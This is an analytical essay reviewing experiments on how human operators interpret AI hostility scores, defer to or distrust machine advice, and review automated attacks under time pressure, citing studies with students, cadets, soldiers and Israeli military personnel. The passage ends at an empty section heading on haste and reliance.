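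Every student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. A person was present in 30 percent of trials. The weaker detector was right on 13 of its 24 alarms (54 percent) and the stronger one on 14 of 18 (78 percent). The researchers told each student one of three things about the detector: its overall accuracy, its predictive values, or its hit rate together with its correct-rejection rate (the share of empty scenes in which it raised no alarm). Students first had to calculate such figures from an example until they got them right, and the detector's own figures stayed on the screen throughout.

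| What students knew (weaker / stronger detector) | Reported a threat without looking | Accepted silence without looking | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: 74% / 90% | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Predictive values: alarms 54% / 78%, silence 92% / 97% | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit rate: 87% / 93%, correct rejections: 69% / 89% | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

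Students who knew that 78 percent of alarms were correct followed only 48 percent of them without looking. Someone who treated 78 percent as near-certainty would have had little reason to look, so this is evidence against students reading a high probability as certainty. In all six conditions, the share of alarms that students followed without looking was lower than the share that were correct. Students also showed no sign of mistaking the hit rate for a predictive value, since those who saw hit rates of 87 and 93 percent followed alarms about as often as those who saw the overall accuracy.

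The kind of figure mattered more when the detector was silent. Students given predictive values made fewer needless checks, and students given hit and correct-rejection rates made the most. Every check took time away from the joystick, so that last group had the lowest total scores. The three groups detected threats about equally well, and their ratings of trust didn't differ significantly.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of blind reporting, so if alarms are right 78 percent of the time, students should follow 78 percent of them without checking. This is doubtful, because students can't tell which alarms are false. If all the alarms sound alike, the best policy is to check every one or none, depending on how much time and attention a check takes. A blind-reporting rate of 48 percent therefore doesn't measure what students believed. Some students also said the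 joystick task was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs.

The experiment does show that people often take a second look when it is quick and easy, but the operator at the base may not be able to. The students also didn't have to tell friend from foe, and they lost at most five points for a wrong answer.

### Why people might give 80 percent too little weight

There is a well-known reason to expect the opposite of rounding up. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, people give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles:

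w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability, *w(p)* is its weight in the choice, and γ is a constant they estimated at 0.61 for gains. For *p* = 0.8, the formula gives 0.873 ÷ 1.437, or about 0.61. The remaining 20 percent receives a weight of 0.26.

These weights would make the operator more cautious. An operator who uses the true probabilities attacks at 80 percent if a wrong attack is less than 4 times as bad as a missed enemy (0.8 ÷ 0.2). With the distorted weights, the limit falls to about 2.3 times (0.61 ÷ 0.26). A wrong attack and a missed enemy are both losses, so Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, 0.69, is probably the better one. With that estimate, 80 percent gets a weight of 0.67 and the limit is 2.6, still well below 4.

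A person can believe that the chance is 80 percent and still give it less weight when choosing. Prospect theory describes this weighting, which happens after someone has read the number correctly, and leaves open whether a hurried operator does so. The theory also treats certainty differently from even a very high probability. Its formula for gains gives 99 percent a weight of 0.91 and 100 percent a weight of 1. If the screen showed "hostile" instead of "80 percent", and the operator took the label as settled, the weight could rise from 0.61 to 1. On this account, replacing a score with a label could do more harm than showing an imperfect score.

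Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that the more confidently an AI called a statement a lie, the more people resisted its judgment. Their 373 participants read short personal statements, such as accounts of car accidents, and judged whether each was true. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each one from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. They moved an average of 19 points toward believing a statement when the AI called it a lie, but only 5 points toward disbelieving it when the AI called it true.

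The scale may explain some of this. If the AI's rating is −48, there is almost no room to give a more suspicious one, and anyone who combines its verdict with their own neutral opinion will move further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people moved further from more confident verdicts only when those verdicts were accusations.

This resistance lowered accuracy. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better of two versions of the AI scored 0.90 alone, and people using it scored 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike calling someone a liar. A checkpoint guard who has been warned about car bombs may assume the opposite, so it would be unwise to count on the same reluctance there.

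### How experience changes the reading

People also learn what a percentage means by seeing how often it turns out to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 online participants. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer and confidence figure for which colour had the most dots. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

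Li and Steyvers inferred from these judgments how participants were reading the figure. Their model takes the log odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and assumes a straight-line relationship:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of displayed confidence

At the start, the average values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. With these, a displayed 50 percent becomes 65 percent and a displayed 80 percent becomes 83 percent. This is rounding up, but not enough to take anyone over a 90 percent threshold. A displayed 99 percent drops slightly, to 98 percent.

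Participants varied widely, though. The standard deviation of *w* was 1.8, and a participant one standard deviation above the average, with the same *b*, would read 80 percent as 98 percent. The operator the critics describe may therefore exist but not be typical. These figures depend on the model, because participants answered only "correct" or "wrong" and never stated a probability.

Experience then changed the readings a great deal. In Li and Steyvers's "standard confidence" condition, the AI was right almost every time it displayed 80 percent, because they had set its confidence much higher for right answers than for wrong ones. By the last trial, the average participant in the model was reading 80 percent as about 98 percent, which was justified in that experiment.

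An operator could learn the same lesson from a run of luck. If a score of 80 percent is accurate, there is still a 33 percent chance that the first five vehicles with that score will all be hostile. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a sure gain of 3 and an 80 percent chance of 4. About a third of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with almost nine in ten of those who learned the odds by sampling outcomes. People who sample only a few outcomes often see too few failures, and they give the failures too little weight.

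This suggests that a new operator who sees "80 percent" along with the consequences of each error may well be too cautious, as prospect theory predicts. An operator who has watched the system succeed for weeks, or whose screen shows only a label, is more likely to treat a high probability as certainty. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with weapons.

Good feedback can correct a false impression. Another group in Li and Steyvers's experiment worked with an overconfident AI. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19 percent in the last ten. However, they learned the truth after every answer, and an operator at the base often would not.

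*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. It also describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, so people do not treat every score as a plain yes. Their decisions didn't improve, however, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In a further study, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall but didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

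### Tests with soldiers

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), a study by US Army researchers, is the closest published test of a hostility score. The researchers put 36 active-duty soldiers in a virtual street and analysed data from 29. A figure in uniform walked toward the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some blocks of trials, the figure had only a box around it. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed an estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), which became more accurate as the figure approached. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to answer.

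Overall, the estimate made little difference to the number of mistakes. But for figures that wore unmixed camouflage but started far away, 18 percent of the soldiers' "enemy" calls were wrong with only the box, compared with 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers are normally careful about calling someone an enemy, and that they relied more on the estimate and gave up some of that caution when the target was hard to see.

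If this is right, it is worrying, because a distant, unclear target is where an operator would want help from a score. But the evidence is fragile. The researchers compared "enemy" calls with "friendly" calls within each display and did not directly test the rise from 18 percent. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, at 6 to 34 percent for the box and 20 to 47 percent for the dots. The published range for the bar is evidently a misprint, since it doesn't contain the estimate. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second.

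Even a firm result would not show whether soldiers read 80 percent as certain. The estimate changed ten times a second, so nobody compared how soldiers responded to a steady 60, 80 or 95 percent. The soldiers also saw the estimate as a bar or dots instead of digits.

Other military studies have the same gap. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which participants used an imperfect identification aid to tell friend from foe. Half of them knew how often the aid's "unknown" response was a correct warning, and this improved their trust and reliance. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* compared two ways of showing target-recognition probabilities on a tactical map. Users understood the situation better when the probability was printed in a label than when they had to hover over a dot to see it. The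 sample was small, and the test measured users' awareness of the situation.

No public study appears to have shown trained operators different numerical hostility scores for otherwise identical targets and recorded when they fired. Such a study would also need to ask operators what they thought the probability was, to distinguish those who misread the score from those willing to fire at a low probability. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target-identification task. The study compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst, so it mainly tests whether cadets defer to a machine, rather than how they read a percentage.

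## Deferring to the machine and distrusting it

The critics' third claim is that operators defer to the machine even when there is reason to doubt it. Experiments have found both this and the opposite. In one study, most people abandoned their own judgment about whom to kill when a robot giving random answers disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from a person. The findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the researchers gave people very different amounts of evidence and counted different things as deference.

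### How much trust is too much

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the screen wrongly labels a minibus hostile and the operator accepts the label. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the target, the software doesn't flag it, and the operator has stopped watching the camera.

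These names fit a supervised weapon awkwardly. The weapon fires unless somebody stops it, so an operator who accepts a wrong "hostile" label makes an error of commission by doing nothing.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. People who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments in front of them showed something else. People with no aid did better at monitoring.

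Algorithm aversion is the reverse of overtrust: people reject a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

Both definitions depend on what the machine's accuracy warrants, and that takes some working out. Suppose an operator judging alone is right with probability *a*, the machine is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

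P(machine right | they disagree) = r(1 − a) ÷ [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

With *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63 percent. An operator with nothing else to go on should side with the machine, and will be wrong in 37 of every 100 disagreements. Deferring to a machine that turns out to be wrong is therefore not enough to show bias, and neither is accepting its output without checking. The students in Du and colleagues' experiment usually accepted the stronger detector's silence without checking, and that silence was nearly always correct.

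### Early experiments with camouflaged soldiers

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied both in a simple version of combat identification. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), they showed university students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present, a question an automated aid also answered.

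The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when that wasn't warranted. So the same person can go from misusing an aid to disusing it after seeing a few errors.

In an earlier paper, *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet and colleagues reported experiments in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but their performance showed that they were more likely to neglect the automated aids. The researchers proposed that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's errors stand out.

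An operator relying on scores of 80 percent would probably encounter such an error within the first five attacks. An operator who learns of the error may start to distrust the system, as the students did. If nobody ever finds out who was in the vehicle, nothing reduces the operator's initial trust.

### A robot that gave random answers

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 undergraduates play the part of a drone crew. In each of 12 trials, a student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

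The student gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, and the student answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, the student chose whether to fire a missile. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

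The robot did not process the photographs. It agreed with the student in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the student was right. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy after a disagreement was only 53.8 percent. Accuracy in those trials would have stayed near 72 percent if students had always ignored the robot and dropped to about 28 percent if they had always followed it. Students almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so accuracy over all trials fell by about 9 percentage points.

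In a second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed even more of the identifications the robot contradicted, 67.3 percent. Their accuracy after a disagreement fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The robot's human appearance and manner mattered little. One version looked like a piece of equipment and, once the task began, only displayed its answer in a text box, much as a targeting screen might. People still reversed 65.1 percent of the time when it disagreed with them.

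The confidence ratings support the critics' argument most. Students who switched answers to comply with the robot became no surer, rating their first answer at 48.9 on average and their new one at 48.4. (These ratings can't be literal probabilities, since someone choosing between two answers should be at least 50 percent sure of the one they pick.) An operator could likewise defer to a score without reading it as certain.

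Holbrook and colleagues describe the results as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The accuracy figures support that, since people followed the robot's advice most of the time even though it was worthless, but nobody had told them so. By the formula above, a student who believed the robot was right 80 percent of the time and was only 60 percent sure of their own memory should expect the robot to be right in 73 percent of their disagreements. Switching was the sensible choice given that belief, but the belief was mistaken. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought the robot was better than themselves switched more often.

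Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the students might have worked out that the robot was guessing, since it disagreed with them half the time. This seems to expect too much of them. A student who was right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a good robot, one that was right 80 percent of the time, in about 37 percent of trials. Such a pair would have about a one in four chance of disagreeing at least six times in 12 trials, so six disagreements were weak evidence that anything was wrong.

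Some features of the experiment also encouraged deference. The robot always agreed with students in their practice trial, and it repeated its opinion just before they decided whether to fire. Once the symbol had vanished, students could check the robot only against their memory. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people deferred to a machine or simply took advice when they were unsure. Students could take as long as they liked to answer, so haste can't explain the result.

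Two details are more reassuring. People were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong, so they had some sense of when to follow the machine's advice. They were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". This resembles Loconte and colleagues' finding that people resist a machine's confident judgment that someone is lying.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft in nine countries

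Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

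In most rounds, respondents then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because people who knew nothing would be wary and people who knew a lot would recognise its limits. They combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top. The peak was close to the average respondent's score of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

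The shape matches the prediction, but the curve measures switching regardless of whether the advice was right. A switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts toward the peak as much as the reverse, so the curve shows how much people relied on the algorithm but not whether they relied on it too much. Its right-hand end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

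Most respondents were poor at identifying the aircraft. In practice they got 2.65 of five right on average, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. Following random advice would barely lower their accuracy, because their own answers were nearly random too. People who did better in practice switched their answers less often, by about 1 percentage point for each extra aircraft they got right. Harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 points when the adviser was an algorithm.

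Respondents followed a human analyst slightly more often than an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but they followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may hold people and machines to different standards, and may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst.

### West Point cadets

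Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly without help.

Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a respondent switched to match an algorithm's wrong recommendation. In easy rounds with advice from an algorithm, this happened in 20 of the cadets' 516 rounds (3.9 percent) and 143 of the civilians' 1,592 (9.0 percent). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The advice was wrong at random in about half of the rounds, so the error rate in those rounds is about twice as high. Their statistical model of the wrong-advice rounds alone, which adjusts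 for differences such as age and sex, gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

Even these figures understate how persuasive the algorithm was, because respondents whose first answer was already wrong had no reason to switch when wrong advice matched it. The more relevant case for an operator is a correct first answer followed by wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues don't report how often respondents switched in that case, but it can be roughly estimated from the practice rounds, in which cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers were equally accurate after practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about 10 percent of the time and civilians about 35 percent.

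| Rounds counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with an algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easy rounds in which the advice was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easy rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

Respondents practiced with no time limit and no hidden features, so their first answers were probably less accurate in the timed rounds than in practice. If so, the figures in the bottom row should be higher.

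Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians', but comparing these figures with their much lower ones for automation bias is misleading. They counted aversion whenever the advice was right and the respondent didn't switch, even if the respondent was already right and had no reason to. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and 229 of those count as aversion. Given how accurate the cadets were in practice, the cadet and the algorithm probably agreed in most of those 229. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the algorithm.

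The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it. Cadets did know much more about AI, but in a model that included AI knowledge, accuracy in practice, and West Point attendance, neither of the first two predicted who made the error. The cadets may simply have tried harder. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, all attended one American institution, and were 72 percent male, while the civilians were 43 percent male.

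Neither group deferred much more to an algorithm than to a human analyst. Across all rounds, cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time for an algorithm and 6.1 percent for a human, while the young civilians switched 12.1 and 11.1 percent of the time. Neither group's difference was statistically significant. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), but the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

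### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study provides evidence against automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface of a real decision-support system and had participants consider proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

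In Shereshevsky's study, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence than strikes based on AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, the more detailed scenarios listed three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal and ethical scholars have assumed the opposite so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

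The complaint is fair, and the sample is far more relevant than one of undergraduates or an online panel. But the comparison with human analysts can't show that participants trusted the software too little, because that depends on how accurate the software was. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by analysts and 70 percent of those proposed by software, and that only half of the software's targets were legitimate. Participants would then have trusted the software less than they trusted the analysts, but still too much given its accuracy.

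It is also unclear what participants were approving. A strike can be a bad idea because the target is misidentified or because too many bystanders would die. Reluctance in the high-casualty scenarios might reflect doubts about the software's identification, or discomfort at letting software contribute to a decision that would kill many people. Shereshevsky doesn't mention a numerical hostility score, so the study shouldn't count as a test of how people respond to one.

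University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which personnel assess target intelligence in simulated scenarios. Participants were approving strikes rather than vetoing them, so the results may not carry over to a supervised weapon.

In an Australian project, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simpler aid, software that draws a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles in a camera feed. In their paper, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without such labels. The results suggest that the labels made little or no difference. This is mild evidence against the critics, since people who deferred to the labels would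 have changed their decisions. It is equally evidence against the hope that labels will prevent mistakes. Opposing effects could also have cancelled out, with correct labels helping in some scenes and misleading ones hurting in others.

### What military people say about trusting AI

Attitude surveys are a poor guide to whether soldiers will defer to a machine. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that American officers can approve the use of AI that they don't trust. Such an officer would appear compliant in a command post despite giving sceptical answers to a questionnaire.

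On Kahn and colleagues' questionnaire, the cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians for trust in AI, 0.61 compared with 0.59, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. The two groups differed more on individual statements. Among civilians, agreement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement was ahead by 7 points. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians were, and also more likely to call it dangerous.

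Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military samples similarly combined a general trust in AI with conservative views about how much it should do without oversight. A soldier can hold both views, and neither determines what he will do when a screen labels a specific vehicle hostile.

### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals after a disagreement. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including switches to the right answer. *Black Box Warfare* compared approval of strikes based on software with approval of strikes based on human analysts. The same group of people could show frequent reversals, moderate switching and a preference for human analysts.

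Much of the remaining difference comes from what people could see for themselves. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, the decisive symbol had disappeared, and people deferred to the robot most of the time. In the easier aircraft rounds, the wings and tail were on the screen, and cadets usually kept a correct answer. Gardony and colleagues' soldiers likewise seemed to rely more on an estimate when the figure was far away. At the base, an operator with a clear daytime picture of a minibus would be in roughly the same position as the cadets, while an operator looking at a blur on a thermal camera at night would be closer to the people in Holbrook and colleagues' task.

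People also deferred more when they were unsure of themselves. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, students who resisted the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 66, compared with 49 for those who gave in. Deferring when unsure is sensible as long as the machine can detect something the person can't. But darkness, distance and camouflage can mislead both the operator and a camera's software, so their errors are no longer independent, and the operator is most inclined to trust the software when it is less reliable than usual.

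Warnings had uneven effects. Holbrook and colleagues' robot told people that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but most deferred to it anyway. Such a vague warning doesn't indicate how often the machine errs, or when. Cadets adjusted to a more specific statement about how much testing the adviser had undergone, and the students Dzindolet and colleagues studied reacted strongly to errors they saw for themselves. Good performance can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An improved targeting system would make fewer errors, but its operators might catch a smaller share of them.

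Training plausibly explains the cadets' better results, though the study can't separate its effect from those of selection or effort. Skill at the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. Respondents who could barely tell the aircraft apart had little basis for rejecting advice, however much they knew about algorithms.

High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to kill on a machine's recommendation, which fits both the Israeli results and the students' reluctance to reclassify civilians as enemies. That reluctance would protect civilians when a strike needs human approval, because an officer who dislikes being responsible for a death can decline to approve it. When an attack proceeds unless someone vetoes it, a reluctance to act could instead lead the operator to let it go ahead. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful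 action, and the operator at the base who presses the button to stop an attack takes personal responsibility for letting a possible car bomb through.

It may also matter whether people form their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn, and Kahn and colleagues all made people commit to an answer first. The operator at the base sees "80 percent hostile" first and forms an opinion afterwards, if there is time. Holbrook and colleagues mention that deliberating before seeing the AI's advice might reduce overtrust, so these experiments may already include a safeguard that the operator lacks.

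Finally, none of these participants was on duty. The cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit, and they faced neither enemy fire nor discipline for a wrong answer. An operator on a long deployment may be tired, have seen hundreds of correct alerts, and have a commander who wants quick decisions. Those pressures could increase deference, while knowing that real people might die could reduce it. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's own procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such procedures would let the same wrong attacks proceed as a biased operator would, even if he doubted every score.

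## Why a few seconds of human review may not stop a wrong attack

Even an operator who reads the score correctly and is willing to overrule it may run out of time. The critics' fourth claim is that ten seconds is too short for a useful veto. Experiments give good evidence that hurried people check less and make more mistakes. Results are mixed on whether haste also makes people rely more on a machine, and in some experiments a reliable machine offset the effects of time pressure.

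### What the operator has to do in ten seconds

Decades ago, the engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked ten ways of dividing work between people and machines, including one that gives the human supervisor "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Dekker and Woods (1999) object in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that such lists leave out the hard part, which is how the supervisor decides whether and when to step in.

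One study examined a plan for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the proposed rules and then tried to resolve invented incidents. Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse.

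The operator at the base faces the same dilemma within ten seconds. The vehicle is far away and ambiguous when the countdown starts, and by the time the picture is clear there may be no time left to act on it. A veto takes five steps:

1. **Notice the alert.** The operator may be looking at another screen or talking on the radio.
2. **Recover the context.** The operator has to remember which road this is, whether a delivery is due, and where friendly patrols are.
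3. **Find independent evidence.** This could be a camera picture, a call to the gate or a second sensor.
4. **Weigh it.** The operator has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to bring an 80 percent score below the threshold for attacking.
5. **Act.** The operator has to select the right vehicle and stop the attack before the weapon fires. The controls matter here. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default.

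Researchers have timed some of these steps. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), soldiers on a US Army firing range took 1.9 seconds on average just to query an electronic identification aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. Correct answers took 2.8 seconds on average when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there wasn't, because people can stop searching once they find one.

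Those volunteers already had the right image in front of them, but an operator must first notice the alert and recover the context. Suppose that takes four seconds of a ten-second window, and stopping the attack takes one. That leaves five seconds to find and weigh evidence, about as long as the volunteers needed to decide that one still image contained nothing. The operator might have time to recognize a school bus in clear view, but probably not to call the gate.

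### What gives way when time is short

When time is short, checking is one of the first things people cut back. Rieger and colleagues had volunteers look for weapons in images of bags, giving one group ten seconds per bag and another group five. After a glimpse of the whole image, volunteers had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they searched. Accuracy was 90.4 percent with ten seconds and 83.7 percent with five. The five-second group searched faster, but it searched a smaller part of the weapon-free bags before calling them safe.

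Most of the lost accuracy came from missed weapons. Hurried volunteers were 9.4 percentage points less accurate on bags with a weapon and 4 points less accurate on bags without one. An operator deciding whether to veto an attack is looking for a sign that it is wrong, such as children in the back seat. If haste affects that search the same way, the operator will give up sooner and miss more of those signs. The volunteers were novices, though, and trained operators might search better.

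Supervising several things at once leaves less time to review each one. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had each participant manage four simulated armed drones with a list of targets to destroy. They compared four levels of automation. At the highest, "management by exception", software handles the routine work and the person steps in only to correct it. Participants performed best on several measures at this level, but their drones also mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often. The experiment is unusually similar to supervising a real weapon, and it suggests that better average performance can hide an increase in the worst errors.

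Delays in that experiment came mainly from operators losing track of what was happening. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that, even with management by exception, time lost in this way reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36 percent.

Overlapping alerts leave less time for each review. If alerts arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance that another arrives during a ten-second review is 15 percent. At four a minute, the chance is 49 percent. Attackers also have a reason to send several vehicles together, and an operator who splits ten seconds evenly between two vehicles has only five for each.

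Long quiet periods cause a different problem by making people more likely to miss what they are watching for. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching artificial baggage images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

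At a calibrated score of 80 percent, one in five attacks is wrong. Wrong attacks may still seem rare to an operator who never learns who was in the vehicles, or whose other alerts nearly all have much higher scores. Making the weapon more accurate is still worthwhile because people would miss fewer errors in total. At Wolfe and colleagues' rates, they would miss 3.5 errors in 100 cases if half the cases were errors, and 0.3 if one in 100 was.

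Finally, the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, so when no veto arrives, a commander can't tell whether the operator agreed, was undecided or was looking elsewhere. Rieger and colleagues used a similar rule, counting a late answer as "no weapon", and one volunteer under time pressure let the time expire on every bag that seemed safe. They also excluded three volunteers, all from the 24 with the five-second limit, who either never answered in the second half of the experiment or answered without uncovering any of the image. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people search, but the published averages therefore leave out the people who failed most completely as reviewers.

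### Whether haste makes people rely more on the machine

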